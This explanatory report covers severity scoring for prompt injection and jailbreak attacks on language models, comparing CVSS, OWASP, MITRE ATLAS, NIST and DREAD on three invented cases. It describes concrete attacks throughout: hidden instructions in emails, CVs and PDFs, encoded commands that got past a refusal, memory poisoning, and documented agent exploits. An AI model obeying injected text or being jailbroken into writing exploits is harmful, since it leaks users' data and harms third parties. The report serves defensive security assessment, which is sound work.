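# Severity scoring of prompt injection and jailbreak attacks on language models

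## What prompt injection, jailbreaks and severity scores are

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways of making a language model do something that its developer or user did not want. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives, and companies now build such models into email clients, shop websites and programming tools. When someone finds a way to misuse one of these products, the people who run it have to decide how serious the problem is and whether to fix it immediately, fix it later or accept it. For ordinary software, security teams have long used severity scores, which are numbers or labels that rank flaws from minor to critical. These scores don't fit language models well, largely because of the way a model receives its instructions.

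### One stream of text

Well-built software keeps commands apart from data. For example, a shop's website might look up a customer by sending its database a command, written in a language called SQL, along with the name the customer typed. If the programmer pastes the name straight into the command, a customer can type SQL instead of a name and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

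A language model has no internal separation between instructions and data. Its input can include the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), which might tell it to answer questions about deliveries and stay polite, along with the user's request and outside material such as web pages, emails, documents and search results. The application joins all of this into one long sequence. The model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, adds it to the sequence and repeats. David C attributes the problem to this lack of separation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An instruction buried in an email can therefore have the same effect as one in the system prompt.

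Developers try to separate their instructions from outside content by putting labels or tags around that content, or by training the model to give the developer's words priority over anything that arrives later. These measures help, and David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking the outside text made injection harder, but they don't stop every attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 papers on these attacks and the defences against them in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They explain that the model still processes everything, labels included, as a single sequence, so hostile text can imitate trusted text. They describe the result as a competition for attention, the internal mechanism that sets how heavily each part of the input counts. A successful attack shifts attention from the system prompt to the attacker's words.

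For this reason David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a fix like the parameterised query. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but he considers language models inherently confusable and so recommends limiting what a fooled model can do.

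### Injection, jailbreak and agent

In this report, prompt injection means an attacker's text that a language model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the application. In a harmless example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, someone tells a translation app to ignore its directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead of a translation.

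In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. The victim is the user, in this case the recruiter, who may never see the hidden line.

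OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose lists of common security problems many companies treat as a baseline. It defines prompt injection more loosely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP counts any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from an attacker or a legitimate user. Taken literally, that includes a customer's badly phrased question that happens to confuse a chatbot. The narrower sense is more useful for scoring, because a severity score measures what an attacker could gain.

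A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model, usually by the user, to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and may also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and stop it if it becomes dangerous. Suppose a model refuses to write malware, and the user asks again, presenting the program as something a character in a novel has to type out in full. If the model now writes working code, the user has jailbroken it. Other methods spread the request over many small steps in a long conversation, or encode it in a form that the model can process but the classifier doesn't detect.

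The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" overlap. Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing tools, reports that OWASP's current list treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct prompt injection, while IBM calls them different techniques. The choice of definition affects which scoring rules apply.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. A coding agent, for example, opens the files of a project, edits them and runs the tests to see whether the edit worked. Wang and colleagues set out the usual cycle:

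1. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request.
2. In some designs it fetches relevant documents from a database.
3. It may reason in writing about what to do next.
4. It produces a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the details, such as "send email" with an address and a message.
5. The surrounding software carries out the call.
6. The result goes back into the same stream of text, and the cycle starts again from the second step.

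The last step is the dangerous one because whatever the tool returns, such as a web page or a stranger's email, is added alongside the developer's instructions and can influence the next tool call. An attacker can trick a chatbot with no tools into producing bad text, but somebody has to read or use that text before it does much harm. For agents, David C advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the same tools. Research has also moved toward indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues classified, 20 concern indirect injection and 17 direct, and indirect injection dominates the work on agents.

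### What a severity score is for

Severity describes how bad a finding would be if exploited and how hard it is to exploit, leaving aside any particular organisation's circumstances. The standard way to express it for software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network or must touch the machine, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how much data could leak. The analyst records the answers in a compressed string called a vector, which determines a score from 0 to 10 by a method explained in a later section. In the current version, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

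The score often accompanies a CVE record, the public entry that identifies one disclosed vulnerability. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds CVSS information to published CVE records. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS is commonly used to work out how severe the flaws on one's own systems are and to help decide which to fix first. A shared scale also lets vendors, customers and regulators discuss the same flaw without each defining "serious" differently.

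Jailbreaks had no agreed severity scale in June 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 commentary, Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access to it worldwide. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several less capable models could reproduce the demonstrations, and it called the case borderline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but without an agreed scale, even a neutral party would have struggled to judge how severe the jailbreak was.

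Several publishers now offer measures or lists that bear on the problem:

- CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams.
- OWASP (2026) publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, with a companion list for agents, and is also drafting a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS.
- Microsoft publishes its own severity table for vulnerabilities in AI systems.
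- Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Unlike the rest, the OWASP Top 10 ranks whole categories of problem, so prompt injection's first place on it doesn't show how serious any single prompt injection is.

### Severity and risk

Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its size, for a particular organisation at a particular time. It differs from severity, though people often confuse the two. According to NVD's page, CVSS "is not a measure of risk". For example, a flaw in a database program might let anyone on the network read every record. One company runs the program on an internet-facing payment server, and another runs it on a disconnected test machine full of made-up names. The flaw is equally severe in both places, but the second company can safely ignore it for a while.

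CVSS can account for some of this. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the base score covers only what is intrinsic to the flaw. Threat metrics adjust for things that change over time, such as whether attackers have working exploit code, and environmental metrics adjust for the organisation that runs the software. In FIRST's view, a score that makes full use of all three comes much closer to measuring risk. Customers are responsible for supplying the last two, and NVD provides only base scores, so most people see a base score, which FIRST describes as a "reasonable worst case". When a vendor discloses a flaw without details, NVD assumes the worst on every question and assigns a 10.0, so that score can reflect either a catastrophic flaw or a lack of information.

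The same distinction holds for attacks on language models. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems. The consequences are almost entirely different.

Likelihood is the harder half to estimate, as OWASP's 2026 list shows. For that edition, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against a record of real incidents. Respan reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and that the incident record counted for a quarter of the ranking and the community's vote for three quarters. Prompt injection came first overall but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would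 also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, and the count alone can't show which explanation is correct.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security people sort harm into three kinds, and CVSS grades each as none, low or high. Harm to confidentiality is "data disclosure beyond authorized users", in the words of the security company Rapid7 (2023). Harm to integrity is unauthorised change to a record, file or setting that ought to be trustworthy. Harm to availability is loss of service. The Eclipse Foundation explains that a low grade for integrity means limited modification, while a high grade means an attacker can change any information in the affected component. For availability, a component that runs slowly gets a low grade and a complete denial of service gets a high one.

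Attacks on language models can harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. An injected instruction can make an assistant send private files to a stranger, which breaches confidentiality. The hidden line in the CV harms integrity because it corrupts a score that the recruiter relies on. An attacker can also harm availability by feeding a model text that sends it into endless reasoning, so that it never answers anyone. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 30 cover attacks on integrity, mostly by hijacking the model's goal or its actions, while four cover confidentiality and two cover availability. Those figures describe what researchers choose to study, and real attackers may have different aims. Wang and colleagues also note that data theft increasingly works through hijacking, so one attack can harm both integrity and confidentiality.

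Under the CVE Program's definition, a vulnerability has to affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a flaw that affects none of them should have no public CVE record. A model can cause harm that is hard to place in any of these three categories, such as by writing abusive text.

### Three cases to score

The later sections score three invented cases.

**Case A: the email assistant.** An office worker uses an assistant, built on a language model, that can read the worker's mailbox and send messages from it without asking for confirmation. An attacker with no account at the company and no relationship with the worker sends an ordinary-looking email containing an instruction to collect the contents of the mailbox and send them to an outside address. The next morning, the worker asks the assistant to summarise the new mail. The assistant reads the attacker's email along with the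 others and sends the mailbox contents to the outside address, without the worker having clicked on anything.

**Case B: the rude chatbot.** An online shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns. Its system prompt tells it to be courteous. A shopper types a message that gets it to write insults in the shopper's own session, where no other customer sees them. The chatbot has no tools and no access to anyone's orders or payment details. The shopper may post a screenshot, which may embarrass the shop.

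**Case C: offensive security work.** A user has a normal paid account with a highly capable model. The developer has trained the model to refuse offensive security work (finding flaws in other people's systems and writing code to exploit them) and runs classifiers to catch what the training misses. The user finds a way of prompting that gets past both. The model then finds a flaw in a widely used program and writes working code to attack it. The developer's servers leak nothing and keep running normally. If the user uses the code, it harms the people who run the attacked program, who may never have dealt with the model or its developer.

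## Deciding what is being scored: one class of threat or several

A security team that receives a report headed "prompt injection" doesn't yet know what it is scoring. The broadest definition in use covers the stolen mailbox in case A, the insults in case B and the exploit code in case C, although the attacker in case A is a stranger and the attacker in case C is a paying customer of the company that built the model. People who work on these attacks disagree about whether they form one class of threat or several. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects scoring because people who give a group of attacks a single name are tempted to give it a single severity too.

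### The argument for one class

Supporters of a single class argue that the attacks share a cause: the model receives instructions and data in one stream, which Wang and colleagues call a lack of "privilege isolation". On this view, hostile text is the same kind of threat whether it arrives by email or is typed in directly, much as SQL injection is the same kind of attack whether it comes through a web form or an uploaded file.

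OWASP's Top 10 lists prompt injection as LLM01. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The edition that replaced it on August 3, 2026 still counts a jailbreak as a direct injection. According to Respan, the attacker's goal of making the model violate its safety protocols sets a jailbreak apart from other direct injections. The new entry also covers instructions that reach the model through images, audio or its own stored memory.

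The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of flaw behind software vulnerabilities, covers the subject in a single entry, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It applies to a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's directions. According to the entry, the consequences depend on the system around the model, and may be offensive text in one product and an attacker's code running on a server in another.

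Prompt injection and jailbreaking share tools as well as a cause. Wang and colleagues found six papers that build injections with gradient methods, which use a model's internal values to search for the text most likely to make it comply. Those methods draw on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had published for jailbreaking models. If the same text-search program can produce both attacks, a defender has some reason to study them together. Even IBM, which treats them as separate, accepts that each can enable the other.

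### Where the shared cause runs out

The missing fix is a model that keeps instructions and data apart as reliably as a parameterised query does. It would prevent the attack in Case A, because the assistant would summarise the stranger's email without following the instruction inside it. In Case B, the shopper is entitled to give the chatbot instructions, so the fix would help only if it also ranked the shop's instructions above the shopper's.

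Separating instructions from data more cleanly would change almost nothing in case C. The user types a request, the model correctly treats it as a request, and no third-party text is involved. The attack succeeds because the safety training and the classifiers failed to stop a request they were meant to stop.

Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, traces a range of attacks to a deeper cause, the sensitivity of a model's learned behaviour to small changes in its input. That explanation covers case C, but it also covers trojans, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, so it supports a much larger class than OWASP's. The boundary is unsettled even within the thesis, which lists jailbreaking as its own attack type and, a few pages later, as a special case of prompt injection.

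Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argued in March 2024 against merging it with "jailbreaking". He uses "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past the model's own safety filters. Pillar Security, a vendor, summarises the reasoning by saying that the attacks target different surfaces, carry different risks and need different defences. It adds that some of the confusion is deliberate, since simpler terms make marketing easier.

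MITRE, a US non-profit, lists prompt injection and jailbreaks separately in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Pillar Security describes ATLAS as filing jailbreaks under prompt injection, which may reflect an older wording, but *LLM Jailbreak* is now a separate entry with its own number. MITRE defines it as getting a model to ignore or override its safeguards and produce what it was intended to withhold, either through prompts or "by modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". This is broader than the usual definition, which covers only prompting. Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it until it stops refusing has jailbroken it by MITRE's definition without injecting anything, so jailbreaks defined this way can't be a subset of injections.

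The two entries still overlap. In MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an adversary may inject a prompt directly "to generate harmful content", which is hard to distinguish from a jailbreak when the model should have refused to produce that content. The techniques differ more clearly in purpose. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim. MITRE describes injection as a possible route to initial access, the first foothold in a system. A jailbreak can serve privilege escalation, where the attacker gains permissions, or defence evasion. Defence evasion is an awkward fit because MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines it as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, whereas a jailbreaker is usually trying to get round the model's own refusals.

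The US standards agency NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal in its 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2. For generative models, the goals are to break availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy, and enable misuse. Misuse means getting around restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use. Case A is a privacy compromise and case C is misuse. Case B could count as misuse or as an integrity violation, depending on whether a rule about politeness is a restriction on use. NIST also classifies attacks by route, distinguishing those that a user types from indirect injection.

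Much of the disagreement arises because each body sorts by something different. OWASP sorts by the effect on the model's behaviour, CWE by the flaw in the product, MITRE by the attacker's method and NIST by the attacker's goal. The same finding can therefore fit into all four schemes without contradiction. None of them sorts by the amount of damage. MITRE grades techniques in ATLAS by maturity, with values such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized", but attackers can use a technique in the wild without doing much harm.

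### Nine ways in which injections differ

Injections vary a good deal even with jailbreaks set aside. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) proposed nine dimensions for describing them. Their taxonomy covers only indirect injection. It treats what the user types as the task, not as a possible attack, so it excludes cases B and C and can't be used to decide whether a jailbreak is a kind of injection.

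Each dimension has two categories:

| Dimension | What it asks | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system's policy trust the source of the text? | Untrusted or trusted |
| Fragmentation | Does the attacker spread the attack over several inputs? | Single payload or multiple payloads |
| Presentation visibility | Does the user's normal view show the text? | Visible or hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Could a reviewer understand the text once it is exposed? | Directly, or only after decoding or translation |
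| Conditionality | Does the instruction wait for a stated condition? | Unconditional or conditional |
| Agent state modification | Does the attacker want to change what the agent keeps for later tasks? | No lasting change or lasting change |
| Topic relation | Does the attack concern the subject of the user's task? | Off-topic or on-topic |
| Intended effect | Does the attacker want different actions, or only different content in them? | Tool selection or content only |
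| Original-task completion | Does the attacker want the user's task to fail? | Disrupting or preserving |

Chang and colleagues included a dimension only if the others couldn't fully express it and if changing its category changed what a defence has to do. Memory is a good example. Some defences track where text came from and stop untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions. But if an attacker's web page persuades an assistant to save a rule in its long-term memory, the rule may come back in a later session as trusted guidance, and a defence that checks only the source will let it through. A developer who had tested only against one-off injections could sincerely claim resistance to "prompt injection" and still have this vulnerability.

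The authors also argue that no one can identify an injection from its text alone. Their example is a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user has asked for a summary, the sentence is material to summarise, and an agent that obeys it has followed an instruction nobody authorised. If the user has told the agent to follow the document, the agent may properly obey the sentence. The sender also matters, since a request for details of a company's stock market launch may be ordinary from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

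The paper acknowledges that this claim has limits. Permission to follow a document doesn't cover everything the document contains, because the user's task and the system's policies still restrict what the agent may do. Ordinary business requests can be ambiguous, but an instruction to copy a mailbox to an outside address is much less so. The scorer therefore needs the user's request and the system's rules about whom to trust, as well as the attack string.

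To show the range, Chang and colleagues classified six attacks that researchers had publicly documented against real products:

- **GitHub MCP:** The attacker posts a normal-looking issue in a public code repository. When the user asks an agent to resolve it, the agent fetches information from private repositories and publishes it in a public pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.
- **Hidden Unicode skill:** The attacker adds invisible characters to a legitimate skill, a set of instructions that a user installs for Anthropic's Claude. When the user invokes the skill, the characters direct Claude to run the attacker's command.
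- **Terminal DNS:** An instruction in a spreadsheet waits until the user asks about a particular customer. The model then prints a control sequence containing data from other rows, and the Mac's Terminal program turns it into a network request that carries the data out.
- **Claude computer use:** The user asks Claude to follow the setup steps in a PDF. Claude rejects a plainly destructive command but decodes and runs an encoded one.
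- **Microsoft 365 Copilot memory:** Copilot summarises a document about Albert Einstein and asks whether the summary helped. Either answer triggers an instruction that Copilot stores in memory, where it affects later conversations.
- **Devin:** One web page gets Devin, a coding agent, to serve its files from a local web server. A second page gets it to open the server to the internet and leak the address.

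Only the skill attack came through a trusted source, only the Copilot attack changed the agent's memory, and only the Devin attack needed more than one payload. In the Terminal attack, the injected instruction didn't need to select a tool, so a check on tool calls could have missed it. The PDF attack came through a document, which makes it an indirect injection, but it worked only because the encoding got past Claude's refusal, as a jailbreak does. OWASP classifies jailbreaks as direct injection, which leaves no obvious place for an attack that combines a jailbreak with indirect injection.

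Chang and colleagues then labelled nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test attacks. Most of the attacks were of the simplest kind: visible, readable, unconditional, delivered in one piece and with no lasting effect on the agent. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to how varied its attacks were. LLMail-Inject, for instance, contains 208,095 unique attack samples against an email assistant, but its designers built them around four scenarios.

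The gaps were measured by taking the dimensions two at a time. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of categories, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together left 19 of these (13.2%) untested. The gaps were concentrated in combinations of the less common categories, where 15 of 36 were untested. This count is generous, because a combination counts as tested if a single benchmark contains it, and because real attacks have nine properties at once, for which the full taxonomy allows 512 configurations.

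A small experiment suggests that the gaps matter. A model rewrote 40 cases from the office-work part of the AgentDojo benchmark so that each attack was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. Against GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded, but seven of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%) did. With CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, 2.5% of the rewritten attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. With another defence, MELON, 20% succeeded, which is one case more than with no defence and probably not a meaningful difference. The rewriting changed three properties together and often the attacker's goal as well, so the experiment doesn't show which change let the attacks through. It does show that a model's 0% result on one set of prompt injections may not hold for another.

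### Can the class name carry a severity?

If two attacks in the same class can receive very different scores in the same system, the class can't be given a single severity score. The comparison has to stay within one system because the difference might otherwise come entirely from the systems being attacked.

Suppose one attacker sends the email assistant from case A an email telling it to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address, and another sends an email telling it to forward last week's canteen menu. The two attacks have the same cause and route, and they match on all nine of Chang and colleagues' dimensions, but the first exposes the company's correspondence and the second exposes a menu. Prompt injection therefore fails the test, as do "indirect prompt injection" and any of the 512 finer configurations for which such a pair exists. Chang and colleagues built their taxonomy to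 compare defences, so this is not a criticism of it.

Case B scores low because the shop's chatbot has no tools and no customer data. A shopper who takes control of it can get insults, a limerick or perhaps a false statement about the returns policy, all fairly minor outcomes. The case can look like an exception because a scorer who rated it "low" from the label "prompt injection" alone would seldom be far wrong. If the shop later lets the chatbot look up orders and issue refunds, the scorer could no longer rely on that label to guess the severity.

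In case C, the same user might use the same prompting technique on the same model to get either working exploit code for a widely used program or an explanation of a common scam that anyone could find with a search engine. The exploit code could do far more damage. "Jailbreak" therefore fails the test just as "prompt injection" does. Splitting the two classes may be sensible for other reasons, but it doesn't produce a class that can be given a single severity.

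OWASP's own categories also span a range of outcomes and severities. The outcomes listed under LLM01:2025 range from disclosing sensitive information to executing commands in connected systems. In the 2026 list, a neighbouring entry called Hidden Context Exposure covers leaks of system prompts and other background material. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the severity of these leaks ranges from informational to critical.

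Defenders of the single class can fairly reply that SQL injection also ranges from trivial to disastrous, depending on what the database holds, and nobody concludes that it isn't a class. Security teams use CWE to name the type of weakness and CVSS to score the particular vulnerability, and the same division would work here. This justifies keeping a single class, but severity then has to be assessed separately.

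The comparison with SQL injection also fails in one respect, because the victim changes between cases A and C. A SQL injection attacker normally targets a system that somebody else runs, and the victims are that operator and the people whose data the system holds. In case A the assistant harms the person it works for, while in case C the model does what its user wants and the harm falls on people who run a different program. A score based on damage to the attacked system will therefore be hard to apply to case C, even when the scorer has every fact about it.

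### What a single class can do

A class can name a cause, guide the choice of a defence or assign a severity, and people often argue about cause while thinking of severity. Of these three uses, a single class is best suited to naming a cause. It fits case A fully and case B reasonably well, and helps a developer understand why filtering and labels haven't fixed the vulnerability. It fits case C only if "cause" means something as general as a model's sensitivity to its input, which is too vague to help an engineer.

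Treating prompt injection and jailbreaks as one class is too coarse for choosing a defence, and OWASP already gives different advice for each. In its 2025 entry (translated into Japanese as *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*), OWASP told developers that safeguards in the system prompt and input handling can reduce prompt injection, but that preventing jailbreaks effectively takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The shop in case B can add those safeguards itself, but only the company that trains the model can make most of the updates.

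In Case A, the most useful label for a defender may be excessive agency rather than prompt injection. Respan explains that the OWASP entry on Excessive Agency, LLM03 in the 2026 list, covers applications that let a model do more than its job requires. Examples are an extension that needs only to read a mailbox but can also send from it, and a high-impact action that runs without anyone confirming it. The email assistant has both problems. The excessive agency label suggests removing the permission to send or adding a confirmation step. Either would probably do more good than the better filter an engineer would look for if the finding were filed as prompt injection.

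David C recommends limiting what a fooled model can do, and this defence does apply broadly to the class. Invicti quotes similar advice from OWASP, to build the system so that when the model is fooled "nothing important breaks". This works in case A whatever trick the attacker uses, and the chatbot in case B already has most of the benefit because it has no tools. It does little in case C, where the text itself is harmful and the user keeps it. So a defender needs at least two groups, one for attacks that turn a model against the people relying on it and one for misuse by the person controlling the conversation. The distinctions that Chang and colleagues draw are useful within the first group.

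Sorting attacks into more groups is not enough to score their severity unless the groups also reflect the outcome of the attack. Microsoft's severity table, discussed in the section on assigning harm, should be read with this in mind.

### What to write down before scoring

A scorer can avoid most of the argument about classes by recording six facts about the finding: the technique, the attacker, the victim, the system, the model version and the outcome. The invented cases specify no model version, but the other five look like this:

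| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Indirect injection in a single email | Direct injection that overrides a courtesy rule | Jailbreak that gets past refusal training and classifiers |
| Attacker | Outsider with no account | Shopper | User with a normal paid account |
| Victim | The worker, the employer and people who wrote to the worker | The shop, if a screenshot spreads | People who run the attacked program |
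| System | Assistant that reads mail and sends it without confirmation | Chatbot with no tools and no customer data | Highly capable model that can find and exploit software flaws |
| Outcome | The mailbox contents reach an outside address | The shopper sees insults | The user has working exploit code |

The record may need more than one entry for technique. The PDF attack on Claude was an injection that also defeated a refusal, and a scorer who recorded only "injection" would omit that Claude had rejected the plain version of the command. If the record includes a label from a public list, it should also include the list's edition, because a label's meaning can change. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in OWASP's 2025 list and means Unbounded Consumption (running up excessive computing costs) in the 2026 list.

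Under "system", the scorer should include what the user asked for, which sources the system trusts, which tools the model can call and whether it keeps memory between sessions. Without the user's request, a reader can't tell whether an attack took place, as the example of the completed report shows.

The record should include the model version because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. All 40 original AgentDojo attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Luna, which Chang and colleagues attribute to their use of a recent model. A score based on last year's version could describe an attack that no longer works, and a customer could not tell if the record omitted the version.

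The outcome needs the most care because what the attacker intended and what the model did are separate facts. Chang and colleagues label an attack by its intended effect and report the observed result separately, since the same text can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an attacker asks for an entire mailbox and receives three messages before the assistant stops, the record should include the request, the three messages, and the number of attempts it took to get them.

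## Estimating how likely an attack is to work

After recording the facts of a finding, the scorer has to estimate how easily an attacker could repeat it. The older frameworks leave this to the scorer's judgement, which suits ordinary software because an exploit that works once against a given version usually works every time. A language model can refuse a request and then comply when the same user repeats it word for word, because most products choose each token partly at random. The scorer therefore also needs a success rate for these attacks, but the older frameworks have no field for one.

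### The CVSS exploitability questions

CVSS 4.0 covers exploitability with five questions. Here are reasonable answers for the email in case A and the jailbreak in case C.

| Question | What the scorer decides | Case A: injected email | Case C: typed jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Can the attacker work over a network, or only from nearby, on the machine itself or by touching it? | Network | Network |
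| Attack complexity | Does the attacker have to get past protections built into the system? | Low | Low, though there is a case for high |
| Attack requirements | Does the attack depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | None | None, if it works reliably |
| Privileges required | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | Low (an ordinary account) |
| User interaction | Does anyone other than the attacker have to take part? | Passive | None |

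User interaction measures only what people other than the attacker have to do. In case C, the user typing the prompts is the attacker and nobody else has to do anything, so the answer is "none", even if the attack takes dozens of prompts. The answer in case B is also "none", because the shopper is the attacker. A scorer who counts the attacker's own typing may answer "active" by mistake. This lowers the score, because CVSS treats an attack that needs a victim's cooperation as harder to carry out.

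Case A involves a second person, the worker, who asks for a summary of the new mail without knowing that one of the emails is hostile. CVSS calls this passive interaction because the worker is using the product in the ordinary way. The rating would be "active" if the worker had to do something deliberate with the attacker's content, such as telling the assistant to carry out the steps in an attachment. It would be "none" if the assistant read every email on arrival without being asked.

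Attack complexity is harder to settle for a jailbreak. "Low" seems the better answer for case C, because the safeguards the user defeated, refusal training and classifiers, are what failed. If defeating them is the vulnerability, counting it again as an obstacle would make every jailbreak look difficult, including one that anybody can copy from a forum and paste. A scorer could still argue for "high", since CVSS reserves that answer for attacks that must get around a protection, and the user had to get around two. In case A, "high" would make sense if the mail product ran a separate injection filter that the attacker had to get past.

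The question about attack requirements comes closest to measuring a success rate. One of FIRST's examples is a race condition, a flaw that the attacker can exploit only when events happen in a particular order, so the attack may take several tries. By analogy, a scorer could answer "present" for a jailbreak that works one time in fifty. But the only other answer is "none", so attacks that work one time in three and one time in three thousand could easily get the same answer.

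Cases A and C differ on two of the five answers. Case B, where the shopper needs no account and no help from a victim, looks the easiest to exploit, although it is worth the least to an attacker.

### OWASP Risk Rating and DREAD

Security teams have other ways to express likelihood. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the four were CVSS, DREAD, which originated at Microsoft, and the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, which is separate from OWASP's Top 10.

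In the OWASP method, the scorer rates eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers (their skill, motive, opportunity and number) and four describe the vulnerability (how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how widely people know of it, and how likely the defender is to miss an attack). The formula is

likelihood = (average of the attacker factors + average of the vulnerability factors) / 2

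For case A, a scorer might give the attacker 3 for skill, 9 for motive, 9 for opportunity and 9 for number, since anyone on the internet can send an email. That averages 7.5. The vulnerability might get 7 for discovery, 5 for exploitation, 6 for awareness and 8 for detection, assuming the company keeps logs but nobody reads them. That averages 6.5, so the likelihood is 7.0. OWASP counts anything below 3 as low, from 3 to below 6 as medium, and 6 or more as high. The scorer rates impact similarly and looks up the likelihood and impact ratings in a grid, where high likelihood with high impact is critical and high likelihood with low impact is medium.

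This method has two problems when the attack is on a language model. The skill factor rises with the attackers' skill, so an injection that an amateur can write in plain English scores lower than one that only experts would attempt. The likelihood score also changes little when the attack's success rate changes. If a new model version cut the success rate of the email in case A from 60% to 2%, the scorer might lower ease of exploitation from "easy" (5) to "difficult" (3), which would take a quarter of a point off the likelihood and leave it high.

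DREAD stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Scorers typically rate each factor on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and average the five. Damage and affected users concern harm, and the other three concern likelihood.

People object most to the discoverability factor. It lowers the score of a flaw that is hard to find, which rewards a developer for keeping quiet about the flaw instead of fixing it. A jailbreak's discoverability score also goes out of date quickly, because a prompt known to one person can spread across social media within a day. Some teams avoid these problems by giving every flaw the maximum for discoverability, but then the factor no longer separates one flaw from another. The factor still has some merit, because a secret prompt endangers fewer people today than a famous one. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, which a later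 section covers, includes discoverability.

DREAD's reproducibility rating is a coarse grade based on opinion, with no stated number of attempts behind it, though a scorer could use it as a success rate. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives four measures of harm from DREAD and CVSS for scoring jailbroken answers. It leaves out discoverability and matches reproducibility to "authenticity", which is whether the answer is factually correct. That is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how often the attack gets an answer at all.

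### Success rates and repeated tries

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Even when the rate is low, repeated attempts can make at least one success likely.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. All of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

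1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 50, the chance that every try fails is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 35th try. Two companies could report 2% and 64% for the same model and both be right, if each gave the number of tries.

In case C, another try takes the user a few seconds. In case A, it means sending another suspicious email to the same worker, though the attacker could also send one email each to fifty workers. The formula assumes the attacks take place. The likelihood that anyone will attack, which forecasts such as EPSS address, belongs with the decision about what to fix.

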